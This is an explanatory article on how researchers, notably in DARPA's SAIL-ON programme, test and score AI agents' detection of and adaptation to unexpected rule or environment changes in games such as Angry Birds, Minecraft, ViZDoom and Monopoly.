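# Games as tests of how AI adapts to unexpected change: Angry Birds, Minecraft, ViZDoom and Monopoly

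## Why researchers test adaptation in games

Researchers use games to test whether an AI agent can adapt when its world changes without warning. They let the agent learn a game, or give it the rules, and then change something, such as the weight of a block, the behaviour of an opponent or the price of a hotel. They record whether the agent detects the change and whether its play recovers. The method took shape in SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in 2019. Its teams worked with versions of Angry Birds, Minecraft, Doom and Monopoly.

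The video game Pong gives a simple example of AI agents failing to adapt. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first player to reach 21 points wins. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had practised the game for 200 million frames. DQN, a standard type of agent, beat the computer's built-in opponent by about 19 points, but lost by about 15 when the researchers made the opponent's paddle stand still whenever the ball was flying towards the agent. PPO, another common type, went from winning by 18 to losing by 15. People coped much better. Volunteers practised an Atari game for ten to fifteen minutes and later played a changed version, and their scores went up in 13 of the 15 games, including Pong.

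The agents had learned to rely on a shortcut. In ordinary Pong the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so agents learn to use the paddle's position to judge the ball's height. They could no longer do this once the paddle froze. One agent, IMPALA, avoided the collapse, slipping only from 9 points to 6. The test was also harsh because none of the agents could keep learning while it ran. It shows how brittle a fully trained agent can be at the moment of a change. A longer experiment, in which play continues well past the change, is needed to find out whether an agent that keeps learning would recover, and after how many games.

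### Novelty, detection and adaptation

Most AI research assumes a closed world, which the agent fully understands and which never changes. *A neurosymbolic cognitive architecture framework for handling novelties in open worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an open world as one where objects, agents and events can appear that contradict the agent's understanding. The usual definition of such a surprise comes from the call for proposals for DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), which defines a novelty as a situation that violates a stated or unstated assumption in the agent's model of its world, including the other agents in it.

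The words "stated or not" cover assumptions that agents pick up in training, such as the Pong agents' assumption that the opponent's paddle follows the ball. A person who just watches the ball never makes that assumption, so the frozen paddle is barely a novelty to them. On DARPA's definition, the same change can therefore be a novelty for one player but not for another. *NovPhy* (2023), a paper on a physics testbed, presents this definition alongside one by the researcher Pat Langley, who defines novelty as a transformation of the elements in the environment, regardless of who is playing. The difference between the definitions is a problem for testers, who can change the environment but can only guess at the assumptions inside an agent that another team has built. An agent may therefore pass a test because the change didn't affect anything it relied on.

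An agent detects a change when it reports that something is different, and adapts when its performance recovers afterwards. It can detect a change without adapting to it. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) gives an example from Monopoly, where a player may build houses on a property only after buying every property of the same colour. Boardwalk, the most expensive square, shares its dark blue with Park Place. If Boardwalk alone turns lime-green, a colour new to the board, any agent that reads a description of the board can report the new colour immediately. To profit from the change, the agent has to work out that Boardwalk is now the only property in its colour group, so its owner can start building without buying anything else. If both squares turn lime-green, the change is just as easy to see but makes no difference to play.

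Ted Senator, who managed SAIL-ON at DARPA, added two steps to these. In DARPA's announcement of the programme, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), he lists four steps a system must take in order: recognise that the world has changed, characterise how, adapt its response, and update its model of the world. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (2024), Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues also call for systems that get better at handling surprises with each one they meet, as an immune system does.

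Adaptation in this sense differs from generalisation, which is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar task. Goss, Steininger and colleagues' *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* (2023), a paper on a Minecraft testbed, describes an agent trained to find an object in a four-room arena and carry it to a target. The researchers generated 1,000 arenas with different passages and wall colours, trained the agent on 618 of them and drew the test arenas from the other 382. The agent succeeded about 94% of the time. But in every arena, walls still blocked the way and carrying the object to the target still completed the task, so the agent never had to give up anything it had learned. Xue, Pinto and colleagues' *Science Birds Novelty* (2022), a paper on an Angry Birds testbed, places unseen game levels at zero on its scale of novelty.

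Chance is harder to separate from real change, because fair dice also produce odd runs. Suppose a tester swaps in a die that lands on six half the time. Three sixes in a row then have a probability of one in eight, against one in 216 for a fair die. But a fair die will still produce at least one such run in about half of all games with 200 rolls, so an agent that assumed the die had changed after every run would often be wrong. It has to gather evidence over many rolls, and in the meantime it may lose because it is playing by the wrong assumptions.

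Kejriwal and Thomas also require a SAIL-ON agent to start reacting as soon as the novelty appears. It may not go offline to collect new data and retrain, which is how engineers routinely deal with change. They distinguish this problem from older statistical work on drifting data and anomalies, much of which concerns quantities whose distribution shifts, as in fraud detection. In a game, the change is more often structural, such as a new kind of object or a different rule, and the agent has only a few separate observations to go on.

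### Why not a real robot or car

The surprises that people worry about happen outside games. *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?* (Baker, 2020) includes an example from Mayank Kejriwal, who led the Monopoly work at the University of Southern California. When the pandemic set off a rush for toilet paper, an online retailer's security system mistook the flood of orders for a cyberattack and blocked them. Such an episode is almost useless as a test of adaptation, because researchers didn't choose its timing and can't repeat it with a second system to see which does better.

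Driving poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. By 2019, developers of self-driving cars had collected data from tens of millions of miles of driving, including rare events, and Senator credited the technology's progress to that data. But those miles were driven on roads with known rules. Senator thought it impractical to collect similar data for military vehicles that travel off-road in hostile territory, let alone for systems in the air or at sea. Waiting for surprises is slow, and Xue and colleagues point out that testers have few opportunities to introduce them deliberately in a real environment.

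Games make it practical to repeat a test of adaptation many times. At the 2021 Angry Birds competition that Xue and colleagues organised, each agent faced six different changes in ten trials each, plus ten trials in which nothing changed. A trial ran to about 50 games, which makes some 3,500 games per agent, and six teams entered. To copy that design with a delivery robot, a tester would have to rearrange a neighbourhood sixty times, put everything back each time, and erase what the robot had learned between trials. A robot's mistakes can also injure someone or wreck the machine, whereas an agent that misjudges a change in Angry Birds only loses a level.

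Not every game is suitable, and Xue and colleagues set five requirements for a testbed. It should be simple enough that an agent struggles only because of the change. Their own testbed gives agents the outline, colours and identity number of every object on the screen, because mistakes in reading a picture could otherwise be confused with mistakes in reasoning about physics. A testbed should also be versatile enough to allow many kinds of change. In Angry Birds, a tester can alter a bird's bounce, add a hostile character or change the goal from killing pigs to smashing wooden blocks.

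The third requirement is that the tester control what changes, when, where and how. Testers can't measure how long an agent took to react unless they know when the change began. Control also helps developers diagnose weaknesses. If an agent adjusts quickly to lighter blocks but slowly to rougher ones, they know they need to improve how it handles friction. The fourth requirement is that the testbed let agents report what they have detected and record those reports alongside their scores, since a score that holds up after a change may reflect understanding or luck. A testbed should also include baseline agents, which are ready-made players that perform acceptably in the normal game. New teams can build on them, and testers can compare other agents against them.

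Simplicity has a drawback, because an agent that receives a tidy list of objects doesn't have to notice, through a camera and in bad light, that something looks wrong. How far success in a game carries over to a real street is a separate and disputed question.

### SAIL-ON

DARPA announced the programme on 14 February 2019 and published its call for proposals a month later. Military operations produce situations that nobody has planned for, and DARPA wanted systems that would respond sensibly to them without retraining on a large data set. "Imagine if the rules for chess were changed mid-game," Senator said in the announcement, and asked how a program would detect that the board had grown, that the aim was now to capture all the pawns, or that rooks could move like bishops.

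In its call, DARPA also criticized how researchers had tested for this. Too often, the people who built a system had also invented the surprises it faced. However honest they were, they would tend to think of changes that their own design could handle. DARPA therefore split the work. Each team in one group took a single domain, usually a game, and built its novelty generator, the software that inserts the changes. A second group built the agents, and every agent had to face several domains, to discourage methods that worked in only one. A government team would check the results and run a final demonstration on a military task. For Monopoly, Kejriwal and Thomas gave agent builders a sample generator to practise on and kept the evaluation generator secret. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), by one of the competing Monopoly teams,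 reports scores from an independent evaluator with separate DARPA funding.

DARPA planned three phases, of 18, 12 and 12 months. According to Baker, work began in November 2019 and was to continue until 2023. The teams had to agree on a classification of novelties. The version in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) runs from objects and agents up to rules, goals and events.

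*Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain* (Chadwick, Soultanian et al., 2022) describes the military demonstration, in which the agent flies a simulated fighter jet and must destroy an ammunition store behind anti-aircraft missiles. The missiles' true range differs from the range assumed in the agent's map of danger. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao et al., 2023) presents a plan to measure detection and adaptation in this setting with the same techniques as the laboratory experiments.

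DARPA's page for *SAIL-ON* lists the programme as complete but gives no end date or results. The evidence on what the agents achieved therefore comes mostly from the participating teams' own papers and from competitions like the one in Angry Birds. Research on how AI adapts to unexpected change has continued since the programme, and *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) draws on agent designs from the SAIL-ON years to study it in terminal agents, AI systems that work through a computer's command line.

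### The four games and the agents that play them

In Angry Birds, the player launches birds from a slingshot at pigs sheltering behind stacks of blocks. Minecraft is a three-dimensional world of blocks in which the player gathers materials and turns them into tools and other objects. ViZDoom is a version of the first-person shooter Doom made for research, in which players mostly move and shoot. In Monopoly, four players roll dice to move around a board of 40 squares, buy and trade property, and try to bankrupt one another with high rents.

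Agents can receive a game either as the picture on the screen or as a symbolic state, a text description that lists the objects in the game and their properties. For example, a single command in the Minecraft testbed returns a map of the terrain, the contents of the agent's inventory and the locations of other characters.

The agents also differ in how they choose actions. The Pong players and the Minecraft agent that carried an object between rooms learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. A planner uses an explicit model of each action's requirements and effects, and searches it for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Goss and colleagues wrote a planner for a task in which the agent must make a pogo stick. It reads one file with the rules of the world and another with the task, then produces a plan to chop down trees, make planks, sticks and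 a tree tap, draw rubber from a trunk, and assemble the pogo stick. It needs no training and still works when the trees are in new places.

A new recipe for the pogo stick would defeat the planner, because people write its rules file by hand and it would keep using the old recipe. But the error would be in a particular line, where a more capable program might find and correct it. A neural network spreads what it has learned over a great many numerical weights, and no single weight holds the recipe. Perhaps for that reason, reinforcement learning did not dominate the early evaluations. Of the first three teams that Kejriwal and Thomas tested in Monopoly, two used techniques such as probabilistic reasoning and planning instead. Their opponents were baseline agents that followed fixed rules of good play and could not adapt.

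## What counts as an unexpected change and how testers design one

The SAIL-ON teams' classification of novelties began with individual things in a game, which could be new in four ways. A new instance, such as an unseen Angry Birds level built from the usual blocks, doesn't count as a novelty. A new class is a kind of thing the agent has never encountered, such as a rubber block. A new attribute is a changed property of a familiar thing, such as its weight. A new representation changes how the agent receives information, such as by measuring positions from the right edge of the screen instead of the left.

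DARPA always meant novelty to cover more than single objects. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, lists nine varieties of novelty from a DARPA presentation that year, from object classes and attributes to capabilities, goals and context. By early 2022, a working group from the SAIL-ON teams had settled on eight levels, which they called the novelty hierarchy. They kept classes, attributes and representations as three ways in which anything on any level can be new. For instance, Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, define level 2 as new classes, attributes or representations of "volitional entities", meaning characters that pursue goals.

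### The eight levels

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) illustrates every level with examples from Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The paper's version adds loose blocks, extra carts and other agents.

| Level | What changes | Example in Cart-Pole |
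|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without goals | Blocks start out moving twice as fast |
| 2. Agents | Other characters with goals | Other agents push with a random force, from half to one and a half times the usual |
| 3. Actions | What other characters do | Agents can transfer a cart's speed to a block |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Carts must keep a minimum distance from blocks |
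| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | An agent can switch to a nearby cart |
| 6. Rules, or environments | Conditions across the whole game | A jolt of gravity tilts the poles every 20 units of time |
| 7. Goals | What characters try to achieve | The score rewards lasting a long time instead of winning |
| 8. Events | Changes that nobody chose to cause | A patch of gravity drifts past and pulls on carts and blocks that are moving |

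The examples for levels 6 and 8 both involve gravity. The jolt at level 6 happens regardless of what the agents do, but the drifting patch at level 8 affects only things that are moving, so an agent can help trigger it by pushing its cart.

Papers number and name the levels differently. *NovPhy* puts interactions fourth and relations fifth, the reverse of the order above. Doctor and colleagues call the sixth level "rules" and define it as constraints on everything in the game, whereas *NovPhy* and Molineaux and colleagues call it "environments" and use it for things such as gravity, wind or temperature. "Rules" suits a board game like Monopoly, while "environments" suits a game with simulated physics like Angry Birds.

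The word "hierarchy" suggests that higher levels are harder, and DARPA's original list came with a tentative ranking. Langley drew from it the testable hypothesis that agents should recover more easily from changes to objects and their attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities. Molineaux and colleagues keep the word only for historical reasons. They expect every level to contain easy and hard changes, though they allow that higher levels may require a more sophisticated model of the world. The SAIL-ON teams ended up grading difficulty separately. Doctor and colleagues report that the teams marked changes as easy, medium or hard to adapt to.

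The level of a change can also depend on how someone describes the game. Making every block in Angry Birds slippery is a change to objects if the description lists friction as a property of each block, but a change to the environment if it gives a single friction value for the whole world. Molineaux and colleagues note that such choices have moved changes from one level to another, and that different SAIL-ON groups applied different standards. For example, the working group mainly had the goals of other characters in mind, but the formal definition of a goal change that Molineaux and colleagues give covers any change in how the game scores performance. A claim that an agent copes with level 7 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the change was.

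### Two theories of novelty

Langley's theory explains what makes something a novelty, whereas the hierarchy only sorts changes. The theory divides an environment into four parts: a setting in space and time, the structures in it, the processes that alter those structures, and constraints on what can happen. A tester creates a novelty by transforming one of these parts. For an underwater vehicle, a tester might reverse the currents (setting), add a species of predator (structures), give the vehicle a blind spot (processes), or change the temperature at which a chemical reaction begins to damage its batteries (constraints).

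Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, instead define novelty by comparison with past experience, and they make the comparison in three places: the world, the agent's observations and the agent's own internal state. A state of the world w′ is a world novelty if

D(w, w′) > δ for every earlier state w that the agent has been through.

Here D measures how much two states differ in ways that matter to the task, and δ is a threshold that the researcher sets. An observation novelty must pass the same test, but D compares only what the agent's sensors receive. An agent novelty is an observation that the agent cannot match to anything it knows, or that it flags as new.

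Boult and colleagues name the cases in which these three do not match. A change in the world that does not affect the observations is imperceptible. A faux novelty is a new observation of an unchanged world, such as a familiar scene garbled by a transmission fault. An ignored novelty is one that the agent mistakes for something familiar.

How much a novelty matters depends on regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action available. A novelty is managed if regret stays close to zero. It is a nuisance novelty if the regret calculated from the full state of the world differs sharply from the regret calculated from the observations. This could happen in Cart-Pole if an invisible pendulum sometimes hit the pole. Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid such cases or allow for them in the scoring.

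The researchers tested the framework on the ordinary, single-cart version of Cart-Pole. Their agent sees the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation speed of the pole, but not gravity, the length of the pole or the strength of a push. Before each move, the agent simulates a push in each direction and chooses the one with the better result. To measure how novel a changed world was, the researchers took the states that came up in it, used the old physics to predict the next state from each, and averaged the squared difference between the predictions and what actually happened.

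This prediction error grew as they changed the strength of the push. Yet the agent balanced the pole as well as before over a wide range of strengths, while still calculating with the old value. Changing gravity or the pole's length made just as little difference. A steady sideways force did hurt the agent's performance, because it changes which way the agent ought to push. Once that force was stronger than the push, no agent could have kept the pole up.

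Langley's theory is useful for designing tests because it amounts to a list of things to alter. Testers can use the framework of Boult and colleagues to judge a change but not to produce one, and judging whether the world is new requires a complete record of the agent's experience. But Boult and colleagues argue that any theory like Langley's must be incomplete, because listing the possible worlds and the transformations between them only describes a larger closed world. Molineaux and colleagues object to the experience-based approach because two agents with different histories may never face the same novelty, which makes them hard to compare.

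Both objections are sound. Testers need Langley's approach to give every team the same change, but they also need to know something about each agent to interpret its score. In *NovelGym*, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, for which the height of a lamp is a new concept but doesn't affect cleaning the floor. They also consider a test that flips the layout of the agent's world. An agent that relies on a particular layout has to find its way around again, but one that steers by LiDAR, which measures the distance to surrounding objects, may encounter nothing new. The LiDAR agent would probably score higher without having adapted. Goel and colleagues therefore want testers to compare an adaptive agent with a non-adaptive one of similar abilities.

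### Choosing changes that make a useful test

Many possible changes would reveal nothing about an agent's ability to adapt. *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation* (Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues, 2022) proposes three filters to remove them. It defines the filters in terms of policies, which are rules for choosing actions based on what has happened so far.

A change is relevant if some policy has a different expected score in the changed game. A new hazard in a distant part of the map that the agent never reaches is not relevant. A change is noticeable if some policy almost always produces a series of observations that would almost never occur in the original game. A difference that the agent's sensors cannot register is not noticeable. A change is controllable if, in the changed game, some policy outscores the policy that was best in the original. An invisible event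 that instantly destroys the agent is not controllable, because the agent has no chance to respond and learns nothing that would help it next time.

The Cart-Pole results include two less obvious failures of controllability. No policy can succeed against a sideways force stronger than the agent's push. After a moderate change in gravity, the old policy works as well as before, so the agent has nothing to gain by learning. In both cases, an agent that adapts would get the same score as one that doesn't.

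*NovPhy* sets a stricter condition: the agent must be unable to solve the task without dealing with the change. In its bowling example, a player throws the ball, the ball rolls along the lane, and it knocks down the pins. If the lane becomes slippery, every successful throw has to take that into account, whereas a new picture on the wall would affect none of the three stages. *NovPhy* also requires that the old solution stop working. This is a good test of adaptation but a poor test of detection, since an agent can report a change as soon as its usual shot fails. For detection, the paper suggests separate trials in which the old solution still works.

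Testers need to take particular care with changes that make a game easier. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a testbed of small grid worlds, classifies changes partly by their effect on the best solution. Suppose an agent needs one key to open a door. Changing the rule to require two keys is a barrier, because the best solution becomes longer. Requiring a different key is a delta, because the best solution stays the same length. Unlocking the door is a shortcut, because the best solution becomes shorter. After a shortcut, an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching a key it no longer needs. Its score wouldn't fall, so testers who look only for a drop and a recovery would miss its failure to adapt.

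### Making the change

The most direct method is to edit the game's code. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023) describes how developers do this in two of the SAIL-ON games. In Angry Birds, they modify the source code, perhaps to change one physical value or to write a new type of character. In Monopoly, they replace one function with another, so that a player who passes Go might pay a wealth tax instead of collecting $200.

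*NovGrid* automates the switch. The user wraps the original game in a second program and chooses the episode at which the game should change. The wrapper counts episodes as the agent trains and, at the chosen one, swaps in altered versions of the functions that reset the game and lay out the grid. After that, for example, the blue key opens the door instead of the yellow one. Somebody still has to write these versions, but Balloch and colleagues supply 11 ready-made examples.

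With these methods, a change written for one game usually can't be reused in another. Molineaux and colleagues avoid this by altering an abstract model of the game instead of its code. They write the model in T-SAL, a formal language they based on those used in automated planning. The model describes the types of object in a game and their properties, the conditions and effects of every action, and the events and continuous processes that no agent controls. A second part, the scenario generator, specifies how each new game starts and how to score it.

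Testers can change either part of the model. R-transformations change how the game works, and Molineaux and colleagues define 30 of them, such as adding an action, removing a condition or changing the probability of an event. T-transformations change the scenario generator. Doubling the starting speed of the blocks in Cart-Pole, from 1 or −1 to 2 or −2, takes only a T-transformation.

Larger changes combine several transformations. To limit how much agents can push, one R-transformation adds a push budget to the model. Another adds a condition to the push action, so that an agent can push only if its remaining budget is greater than the force of the push. A third adds an effect that subtracts this force from the budget with each push. A T-transformation then starts every agent with a budget of 100.

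These operations don't refer to carts or poles, so a program can apply them at random to any game modelled in the language. Dannenhauer and colleagues calculated that a single step, using an earlier set of 24 transformations, could turn one planning exercise, Data Network, into at least 1,570,323 different versions. Two other exercises from the same planning competition each had more than 40,000 possible versions.

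The three filters matter because most of these versions would be useless as tests. So far the researchers have tested only the relevance filter, and only on Data Network. They looked for new effects that could attach to an existing action or event, and found 136. For each one, a planner made one plan with the changed model and another with the original model, and the researchers ran both in the changed world. They counted a change as relevant if the two plans' costs differed on any of ten practice problems.

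All 136 changes were relevant, and they also affected results on the competition's own problems. However, the researchers had set up the practice problems so that the altered action or event could occur from the start, which weakens this evidence. Many of the changes had only a small effect, a good number made the problems easier, and a few made them trivial. Only a few made them harder, and only slightly. The experiment shows that a program can find relevant changes without human help, but not yet that it can find changes that are hard to adapt to.

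### Secrecy and the designer's imagination

SAIL-ON's test changes need to be secret because a builder who learns that passing Go will cost money can write a line of code to handle it. The tax is then no longer a novelty for that agent, and a good score reflects the builder's foresight. Publishing a set of changes causes the same problem, since later teams can practise on them. Langley also recommends introducing changes at random times so that an agent cannot learn when to expect one.

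If evaluators keep their changes secret, outsiders cannot repeat the evaluation or check that the changes were fair until the evaluators release them. Automatic generation could reduce this problem, because testers could publish the generator and the model, then generate new changes for each evaluation and release them afterwards.

Keeping changes secret does not remove the bias that Dannenhauer and colleagues see in changes designed by people. They argue that an agent's success with these changes may not carry over to ones that nobody has thought of. For example, a designer may keep inventing new kinds of object and neglect actions and events, as Bercasio and colleagues observe. However, Dannenhauer and colleagues acknowledge that almost all the changes in the existing testbeds already pass the three filters, because people have a good sense of what makes a fair test.

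Bercasio and colleagues try to combine the strengths of both approaches in the process they used for Monopoly and ViZDoom. A developer writes a model of the game, has a program generate at least 100 changes, and picks a promising one. The developer then adds it to the real game, tests it on a baseline agent, and revises it if it barely affects the agent's results. Each change takes two to four hours, not counting the time spent writing the model. The program can generate changes the developer might never have thought of, but the developer still relies on taste to choose which ones to test on agents.

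A fully automatic filter would remove that choice, but people would still decide what can change. The generator can only rearrange what its model contains, so anything the modeller left out stays fixed. Boult and colleagues raise this objection to generative theories, and adding more random changes doesn't answer it. T-SAL, for instance, cannot describe which parts of the world an agent can observe. Molineaux and colleagues give the example of a robot losing its GPS signal, which is fairly common outdoors but which their generator could never produce.

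## How a trial is run and scored

A trial is a sequence of tasks, each usually a single game or level. It begins with the normal game, and then testers switch to a changed one. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, describes the procedure that the SAIL-ON teams used and several of the accompanying measures.

### The steps of a trial

The agent first trains on the normal game, unless it follows fixed rules and needs no training. The trial starts with normal tasks, which the agent attempts once each in a set order. It isn't told how many there will be. The tester then introduces a change that lasts until the end of the trial, though its details can vary between tasks. In Monopoly, for example, Kejriwal and Thomas may use three dice in one game and five in the next.

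After every task, the testers record how well the agent did and its estimate of the probability that the game has changed. In the 2021 Angry Birds competition, Xue and colleagues treated any estimate above 0.5 as a report of a change. When the trial ends, the testers reset the agent, which erases everything it learned during the trial. Otherwise, an agent that had encountered a bouncier bird in one trial would start the next already prepared for it.

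Luck affects the result of any single trial, so testers run many. *NovPhy* combines eight changes with five physical scenarios, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig, and gives each agent 40 trials on each of the 40 combinations, or 1,600 in total. Each trial has 1 to 40 normal tasks and 40 changed ones. If an agent detects a change in half of 40 trials, the standard error is still about 8 percentage points.

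The 47 human volunteers in NovPhy played ten much shorter trials each, with one to four normal tasks and four changed ones. Unlike the agents, the volunteers could not be reset between trials, and they had to say after every level whether they had noticed a change. They probably expected a change after a trial or two, so their detection scores are hard to compare directly with the agents' scores.

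### Hiding the switch

Varying the switch point prevents an agent from relying on timing to report the change, but only if the range of possible points stays secret. In NovPhy, at most 40 normal tasks come before the switch and 40 changed tasks follow it, so task 41 always contains the change. A program that always reported a change at task 41, without looking at the game, would be right in every trial.

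The same trick would have worked in the 2021 competition, where trials had at most ten normal games followed by 40 changed ones. To rank the agents on detection, the organisers subtracted the average delay from 40 and multiplied the result by the share of trials with a correct detection. A program that always reported a change at game 11 would have been correct in every trial after at most 11 changed games, and would have scored at least 29. The best entrant scored 26.3. The teams didn't know these settings, so they could not have planned for them.

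Trials in which nothing changes guard against such guessing, because every report in them is a false alarm. In the 2021 competition, however, they did not count towards the detection award. Unchanged trials also give an over-sensitive agent more chances to raise a false alarm. An agent with a 2% chance of raising one on each normal task will get through ten tasks without a false alarm about 82% of the time, but through 40 only about 45% of the time. A short normal phase therefore makes such an agent look more reliable than it is. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) avoids this by measuring false alarms separately, in the unchanged training environment.

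### Telling the agent about the change

In an uninformed evaluation, the testers do not tell the agent when the change occurs, so it has to detect the change as well as adapt to it. In an informed evaluation, they announce the change and score only adaptation. Running the same agent both ways would show how much worse it performs when it has to detect the change itself. NovPhy tests its seven learning agents only informed and its rule-based agents only uninformed, so it does not make this comparison. The learning agents' scores therefore show only how well they relearn after being told of the change.

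The announcement gives the agent only the timing of the change, so the agent still has to work out what is different. *When Successful Strategies Fail*, the study of AI agents that work through a computer's command line, also tests the effect of telling agents what has changed. Each task comes in three versions: the original, a changed one, and a changed one whose instructions describe the change but not how to deal with it. On one set of 140 tasks, the average pass rate of seven language models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% when the instructions did not mention the change. Describing the change recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover and understand the change, and the rest from the difficulty of dealing with it once it was known.

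### Scoring detection

Accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent correctly labels as normal or changed, can be a misleading measure of detection. In a trial with ten normal tasks and 100 changed ones, an agent that reports a change from the first task onward is right 91% of the time without having detected anything. Accuracy can also hide differences between agents. When Pinto and colleagues tested two Angry Birds agents on different changes, both had an accuracy of 35%, but one correctly detected its change in 44% of trials and the other in 74%.

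They therefore count whole trials instead of tasks. A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent reports a change after it occurs and never before. The share of correctly detected trials (CDT) is

CDT = C / T,

where T is the number of trials and C the number that the agent detects correctly. The detection delay (DD) is

DD = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_C) / C,

where each d is the number of changed tasks in a correctly detected trial up to and including the one at which the agent reports the change.

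Suppose an agent plays four trials with ten changed tasks each. In the first trial it reports the change at the third changed task, and in the second at the fifth. In the third it raises a false alarm before the switch, and in the fourth it reports nothing. It correctly detects the change in two of the four trials, so CDT is 2/4 = 0.5. DD is the average delay in those two trials, (3 + 5)/2 = 4.

DD leaves out the trials in which detection failed, so a worse detector can get a better score. If the agent had also missed the change in the second trial, its CDT would have dropped to 0.25 but its DD would have improved from 4 to 3. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) instead includes the failures in the average. Its Monopoly agent detected 73.8% of the changes, each within a single step, but the paper reports an average delay of 5.86 steps because it also counts the full length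 of the games in which the agent missed the change. The agent's DD would have been one step.

Delays from different papers may also differ by one. Pinto and colleagues count only the changed tasks before the report, so the delay in the example would be 3 instead of 4. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the final SAIL-ON measures, which use the same count.

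CDT treats a false alarm and a missed change as equally bad, though their consequences may differ in practice. A false alarm could lead an agent to abandon a strategy that still works, while a missed change could leave it using one that doesn't. Pinto and colleagues suggest also reporting the share of trials with a false alarm, which is 0.25 in the example.

Some changes are impossible to detect in a particular trial. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) describes an object that looks ordinary and lies out of reach, so the agent can't detect the difference by sight or touch. In Monopoly, chance can also keep a change hidden. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) reports that its agent sometimes went through an entire evaluation without taking the action that would have revealed the change. A low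 CDT may therefore reflect the test as much as the agent. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* makes delays fairer by counting only from when the change first becomes observable.

### Scoring adaptation

To measure adaptation, testers look at how often the agent passes the changed tasks. Let n be the number of changed tasks in each trial, and let sᵢ be the share of trials in which the agent passes the i-th of them. The area under the success curve (AUS) is the average over all the changed tasks:

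AUS = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ, for i from 1 to n.

Asymptotic performance (AP) is the average over only the last m of them:

AP = (1/m) × Σ sᵢ, for i from n − m + 1 to n.

NovPhy's printed formula for AP starts the sum at n − m, which includes one task too many. With m = 20, as in the paper, an agent that passed every task would score 1.05.

Suppose the agent in the example fails the first six changed tasks and passes the last four in every trial. Its AUS is 4/10 = 0.4, and its AP over the last four tasks is 4/4 = 1.0. An agent that passed all ten tasks would also have an AP of 1.0, because AP doesn't measure how long recovery took. AP also depends on how many of the final tasks the tester counts. Over the last five, the first agent's AP would be 0.8.

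Faster recovery raises an agent's AUS, but an agent that recovers slowly can have the same AUS as one that never improves. An agent that passes four out of ten changed tasks throughout also has an AUS of 0.4. Its AP would be about 0.4 too, lower than that of an agent that recovered, so using both measures distinguishes the two.

Goel and colleagues measure how quickly an agent adapts by counting the steps it takes after the change until its performance levels off. In one test, fences appear around the trees in their Minecraft-like world, and the agent has to break through to reach the wood. An agent using only reinforcement learning needed about 700,000 steps to adapt, while one that combined it with a planner needed about 66,000. Their final success rates were almost the same, at 92% and 95%. To use this measure, testers must let agents play for as long as they need. A trial with only 40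 changed tasks may end before a slow learner adapts, making it appear unable to do so.

Goel and colleagues also compare how long the agent takes to complete a task before and after the change. This can show whether the agent found a new shortcut, which its pass rate would not show.

### Separating skill from adaptation

AP and AUS both reflect how well the agent performed before the change. Suppose one agent passes 90% of tasks before a change and 60% after it, while another passes 50% before and after. The first has the better score on the changed tasks, even though it lost a third of its performance and the second lost nothing.

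Dividing an agent's score after the change by its score before shows how much of its performance it kept. Subtracting the scores can hide this, because weak agents have fewer points to lose. On a second set of command-line tasks in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, the pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 93.2% to 71.7% and that of Mistral-Large-3 from 32.4% to 10.3%. Both lost about 22 points, but GPT-5.5 kept more than three quarters of its original pass rate and Mistral-Large-3 less than a third.

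Neither calculation shows whether the change made the game itself harder or easier. To find out, testers can give the same changed tasks to a baseline agent that has no means of adapting. The SAIL-ON evaluators used two measures of this kind. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent's score after the change with the baseline agent's score before it:

NRP = agent after / baseline before.

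Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the change:

PTI = agent after / (agent after + baseline after).

A PTI above 0.5 means the agent did better than the baseline agent in the changed game. The evaluators calculated it over all the changed tasks, and separately over the first tenth and the last tenth of them.

Pinto and colleagues show why the second comparison matters. They used an earlier form of NRP, also on a scale where 0.5 means equal scores. One change in Angry Birds made high scores much harder for every agent to reach. After it, an agent scored only 0.12 against the baseline agents' old performance but 0.74 against their performance in the changed game, where it earned nearly three times as many points as they did. A different change made the game easier. Another agent then scored 0.52 against the baseline's old performance but only 0.49 against its new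 one, so it had benefited from the easier game without adapting any better than the baseline agents.

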